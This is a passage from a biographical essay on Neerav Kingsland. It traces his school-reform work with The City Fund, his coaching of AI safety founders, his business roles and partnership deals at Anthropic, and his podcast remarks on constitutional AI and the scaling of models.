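Tennessee was an early test of whether the approach would work elsewhere. A study found that the Achievement School District, which worked mostly in Memphis, had produced no gains in test scores after five years. The City Fund left this study out of both its presentation to donors and its later website, although two of its founding members had helped create or run the district. Kingsland was more open on his blog, where he wrote that he had predicted the effort would work and that the results had differed. He later blamed the difficulty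 of turning around whole schools. Charter takeovers in Boston did help students, while a study of a small number of schools taken over in Atlanta found mixed results after two years.

In late 2025 The City Fund and Bloomberg Philanthropies jointly announced $20 million for charter schools linked to historically Black colleges. In the announcement, The City Fund said it was investing in two dozen cities, had helped to open more than 200 schools and create 112,500 charter places, and was reaching more than 1.3 million students through its work. That is a large expansion, but The City Fund had promised donors ten "fully adopted" cities by 2021, which is a stricter measure than the number of cities receiving money. The figures also do not show whether students learned more.

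No independent study appears to have measured the effect of The City Fund's grants across its cities. Such a study would be difficult because the organisation chose places that were ready to adopt its ideas and might have changed anyway. The Mind Trust, for example, had been reshaping Indianapolis schools for over a decade before The City Fund existed. It has helped launch more than 50 charter schools and is using a federal grant to expand into Connecticut, according to Chalkbeat's *The Mind Trust is taking its approach on the road* (2026).

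In 2018 Kingsland told The 74, another education news site, that The City Fund's effort might be "just not the right focus". He said early childhood education, more public funding or giving poor families money might turn out to help students more, though he did not think they would.

### His departure

Kingsland was still answering questions for The City Fund in 2020. He had probably left by October 2024, when an archived conference biography listed him at Anthropic, but the date he left is unclear. Marlon Marshall was chief executive by the time of the Bloomberg announcement, which does not give his start date. The Org and InfluenceWatch's *The City Fund* still list Kingsland as managing partner, evidently from old information.

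## Why did he move to AI, and what has he done at Anthropic?

Kingsland was interested in AI about a decade before he worked at an AI company. In a 2013 interview for Education Next, Andy Smarick, a fellow school reform advocate, asked him about ideas outside education and brought up "The Singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Kingsland joked about keeping tabs on "our future overlords" and said he had a "huge interest in artificial intelligence". He expected it to be humanity's next major disruption, after language, farming, industry and information.

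His interest at that point was mostly philosophical. AI made him wonder what it means to be sentient, and he said it put education reform in context, because "the world is vaster than our daily occupations". Apart from the joke, he did not mention its dangers, and he gave no hint that he wanted to work on it. He then spent at least seven more years on schools. The interview shows that he was interested in AI years before he changed careers, but not why he changed when he did.

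### Coaching founders

Kingsland went from The City Fund to working as an executive coach for founders in AI safety, according to the biography published with his October 2024 appearance on Telco in 20, a podcast for telecoms executives (*Anthropic’s BIG PLANS for telco*, 2024). AI safety is the field that tries to make AI systems reliable and keep them from doing serious harm. MWC Barcelona also reports that he coached founders of AI safety start-ups before he joined Anthropic.

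An executive coach usually helps people run an organisation, for example by talking through whom to hire or how to deal with a board, and does not need to be an expert in what the organisation makes. Kingsland had a good deal of relevant experience, since NSNO had picked and trained people to start schools, and he had run one non-profit and co-founded another. It is unclear which founders he coached, for how long, or whether any of their companies succeeded.

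He does not seem to have published his reasons for moving to AI, though he may have explained them somewhere, perhaps on social media. When he left NSNO, he explained why in interviews. By 2024 he was describing his blog, where he had announced The City Fund, as something he used to write.

Kingsland came closest to explaining his move on the podcast. Asked why Anthropic put so much weight on safety, he said that AI could be the most powerful technology humanity has ever invented, that this power brought a responsibility to make it safe, and that this was why "we" had founded the company. But he was not a founder, and he was giving the company's reasons. His choice to coach safety founders first suggests that the subject mattered to him, but it fits equally well with a general interest in a fast-growing field. No known statement of his resolves the question.

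### When he joined, and as what

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI over AI safety. It develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses.

Kingsland was working at Anthropic by 14 September 2023, when BCG (2023), the management consultancy, announced a partnership with it and quoted him as Anthropic's head of strategic partnerships. He must have stopped running The City Fund between 2020 and September 2023, early enough to leave time for the coaching. He may have joined Anthropic before its August 2023 deal with the South Korean operator SK Telecom, since he told the podcast how "we" had looked for telecoms partners. But he also used "we" when describing the company's founding, so the word is weak evidence of when he joined.

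The podcast introduced him on 15 October 2024 as head of business development, his next dated title. MWC Barcelona's biography, online that same month, lists him as Chief Business Officer, though its text calls him only "a business leader at Anthropic". He may have just been promoted, or one of the two titles may be wrong.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives him a fourth title in an undated video, calling him Anthropic's Head of Global Accounts. "Accounts" here means large customers. In the accompanying text, AWS announces that Claude is "now available" through Amazon, so the video probably dates from early in the companies' partnership, which began in 2023. It is unclear whether this was a separate post or another name for one of the others.

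### Paying for the computing

MWC Barcelona credits Kingsland with leading "efforts in fundraising, sales, and partnerships". These are closely connected at Anthropic. Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips, which the company has to pay for before the model earns anything. Once the model is on sale, every answer it gives uses more computing. Investors cover the gap between spending and income, sales narrow it, and a partnership with a large company can bring in both investment and sales.

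The clearest example is Amazon, which had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by the time of the podcast. Kingsland praised Amazon there as a source of capital and expertise and as a partner in "going to market together". The two companies sold Claude through Bedrock, an AWS service that lets businesses use AI models on Amazon's cloud. Companies that already kept their data with Amazon could use Claude there, and Anthropic would not train its models on that data. Kingsland thought this would appeal to large companies, Anthropic's main target.

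Anthropic later announced another $4 billion from Amazon and made AWS its primary computing provider, both for general use and for training models. The two companies also work together on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon is an investor, a supplier and a sales channel, and some of its investment presumably comes back as payment for computing. In 2026 Amazon agreed to invest a further $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude platform into AWS accounts*. If Amazon pays all of it, its total investment will reach $33 billion.

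The SK Telecom deal was similar but smaller. Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) describes how the operator became both a customer and an investor, and the podcast put the deal at $100 million. Anthropic would fine-tune a general model, training it further on examples from telecoms, to handle customer service, marketing and sales in several languages. Kingsland said that engineers from both companies worked on it together from the first day. They started with customer service, which he considered the easiest gain, and were aiming for a full virtual agent, which he thought might take a year or two. He expected AI to later write individual marketing emails by the million, help technicians repair phone tower equipment, and do office work in finance and strategy.

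The BCG partnership gave Anthropic a way to reach customers. BCG's consultants would use Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, to summarise research and draft documents, and would help clients run their own trials. Kingsland's link to this deal is the best documented, because he spoke for Anthropic in the announcement, but a quotation in a press release does not show who negotiated the terms. No source found names him as the negotiator of the Amazon or SK Telecom deals, or says which funding rounds he led.

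### New executives around him

Anthropic grew very quickly during these years and hired specialists for work that overlapped with his. In May 2024 it hired Krishna Rao as chief financial officer to shape its financial strategy and operations (Anthropic, 2024). In July 2025 it announced that Paul Smith, who had worked at Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, would become its first chief commercial officer (Anthropic, 2025). Smith's regional heads took charge of selling to large companies around the world.

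Anthropic's count of its business customers grew from fewer than 1,000 in 2023 to more than 300,000 two years later. Kingsland worked on sales and partnerships for at least part of that time, but it is impossible to say how much he contributed to the growth. The company attributed the growth to its technical staff, its research and its focus on safety.

A company can have both a chief business officer and a chief commercial officer. In many companies the first handles partnerships and investments while the second runs sales, though there is no fixed rule. Smith's arrival therefore does not mean that Kingsland left or lost his title. But no source dated after October 2024 seems to confirm his current job, so "Chief Business Officer" is best read as his most senior title on record, which he may or may not still hold.

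### Did he lead global affairs?

There is no good evidence that Kingsland has led global affairs at Anthropic. In a company, "global affairs" usually means dealing with governments and public policy, and other people have held that role at Anthropic. Michael Sellitto was Head of Global Affairs by May 2025. He directed cybersecurity policy on the White House's National Security Council staff from 2015 to 2018 and then helped set up Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, according to *Michael Sellitto*, a biography published by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

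On 4 August 2026 Anthropic created a more senior post, Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments. It appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. Cuéllar gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would report to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

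Cuéllar was the first to hold the post, so Kingsland cannot have held it before him. Kingsland could in theory have led global affairs under the older title, before Sellitto or alongside him, but all his known dated titles concern business. The CNAS biography is undated, so it does not show whether Sellitto kept his title after Cuéllar's appointment. The confusion most likely comes from the AWS video, which uses the title "Head of Global Accounts", one word different from Sellitto's "Head of Global Affairs".

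### What he has said about AI

Kingsland's known public remarks on AI as an Anthropic executive come mainly from the 2024 podcast. His listeners were potential customers, and he had an obvious interest in persuading them that AI was safe and worth buying soon.

He argued for safety partly on commercial grounds, saying that an AI system that talks to a company's customers represents its brand and has to reflect its values. He then explained how Anthropic trained its models. Developers had previously trained models on text from the internet and hired thousands of contractors to rate the answers. The contractors made mistakes, and nobody knew much about them, even though their judgements shaped the model. Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, instead used a written set of principles, drawn from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's trust and safety rules. One AI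 model rated another's answers against the principles, and Anthropic used these ratings to train the second model. Kingsland called this a "major breakthrough" because it gave the company more direct control and let it make changes quickly.

Publishing the principles helps outsiders see what a developer is aiming for, but it does not settle whose values they should reflect, because the company still picks them. Kingsland's answer was a base constitution of "core rules we can all agree on", with room for industries such as law and finance to add their own. This mix of common rules and local freedom resembles relinquishment, although he did not make the comparison.

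He also thought it plausible that language models would be a thousand times more powerful within five to six years. He said a model depends on its chips, the quality of the research and code behind it, and its data, and that chips and research were each improving two- to threefold a year. He multiplied the two higher figures to get ninefold, then rounded that to tenfold "every year or two".

His estimate of five to six years for a thousandfold gain is more cautious than it sounds, because it fits the lower end of his range. Twofold yearly gains in both chips and research make fourfold a year, which comes to 1,024 after five years. At ninefold a year, models would pass a thousandfold in a little over three years. The word "powerful" is the weak point, because he was multiplying what goes into a model, and a thousandfold increase in inputs does not make a model a thousand times better at any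 particular task. His claim that three to five years of further improvement were already "baked into" the work under way was safer.

He said much less about the effects on society. When the podcast's host, Danielle Rios, said her own company would need fewer people as it used more AI, Kingsland replied that it was important to be open about the scale of the change. He was "highly confident" that society would end up richer and more productive, but said "these transitions can be tough" and that companies, policymakers and governments would have to work together on them. He did not say who might lose out or what governments should do. In his writing on schools, by contrast, he set out exactly what government should regulate and listed the weaknesses in his own argument, though a 20-minute podcast gave him little room to do either.

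Kingsland does not appear to have commented publicly on any specific AI law or on exports of AI chips. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have stated the company's positions on both. Amodei has said that in 2025 Anthropic backed laws in California and New York requiring AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough to justify stricter, binding regulation.

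Amodei has also opposed selling advanced chips to China. In January 2026, as the United States moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors there, he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic had already called for tighter controls in *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, its 2025 response to a federal rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The company wanted to adjust the tiers and warned of widespread smuggling, including a case in which smugglers packed processors with live lobsters.
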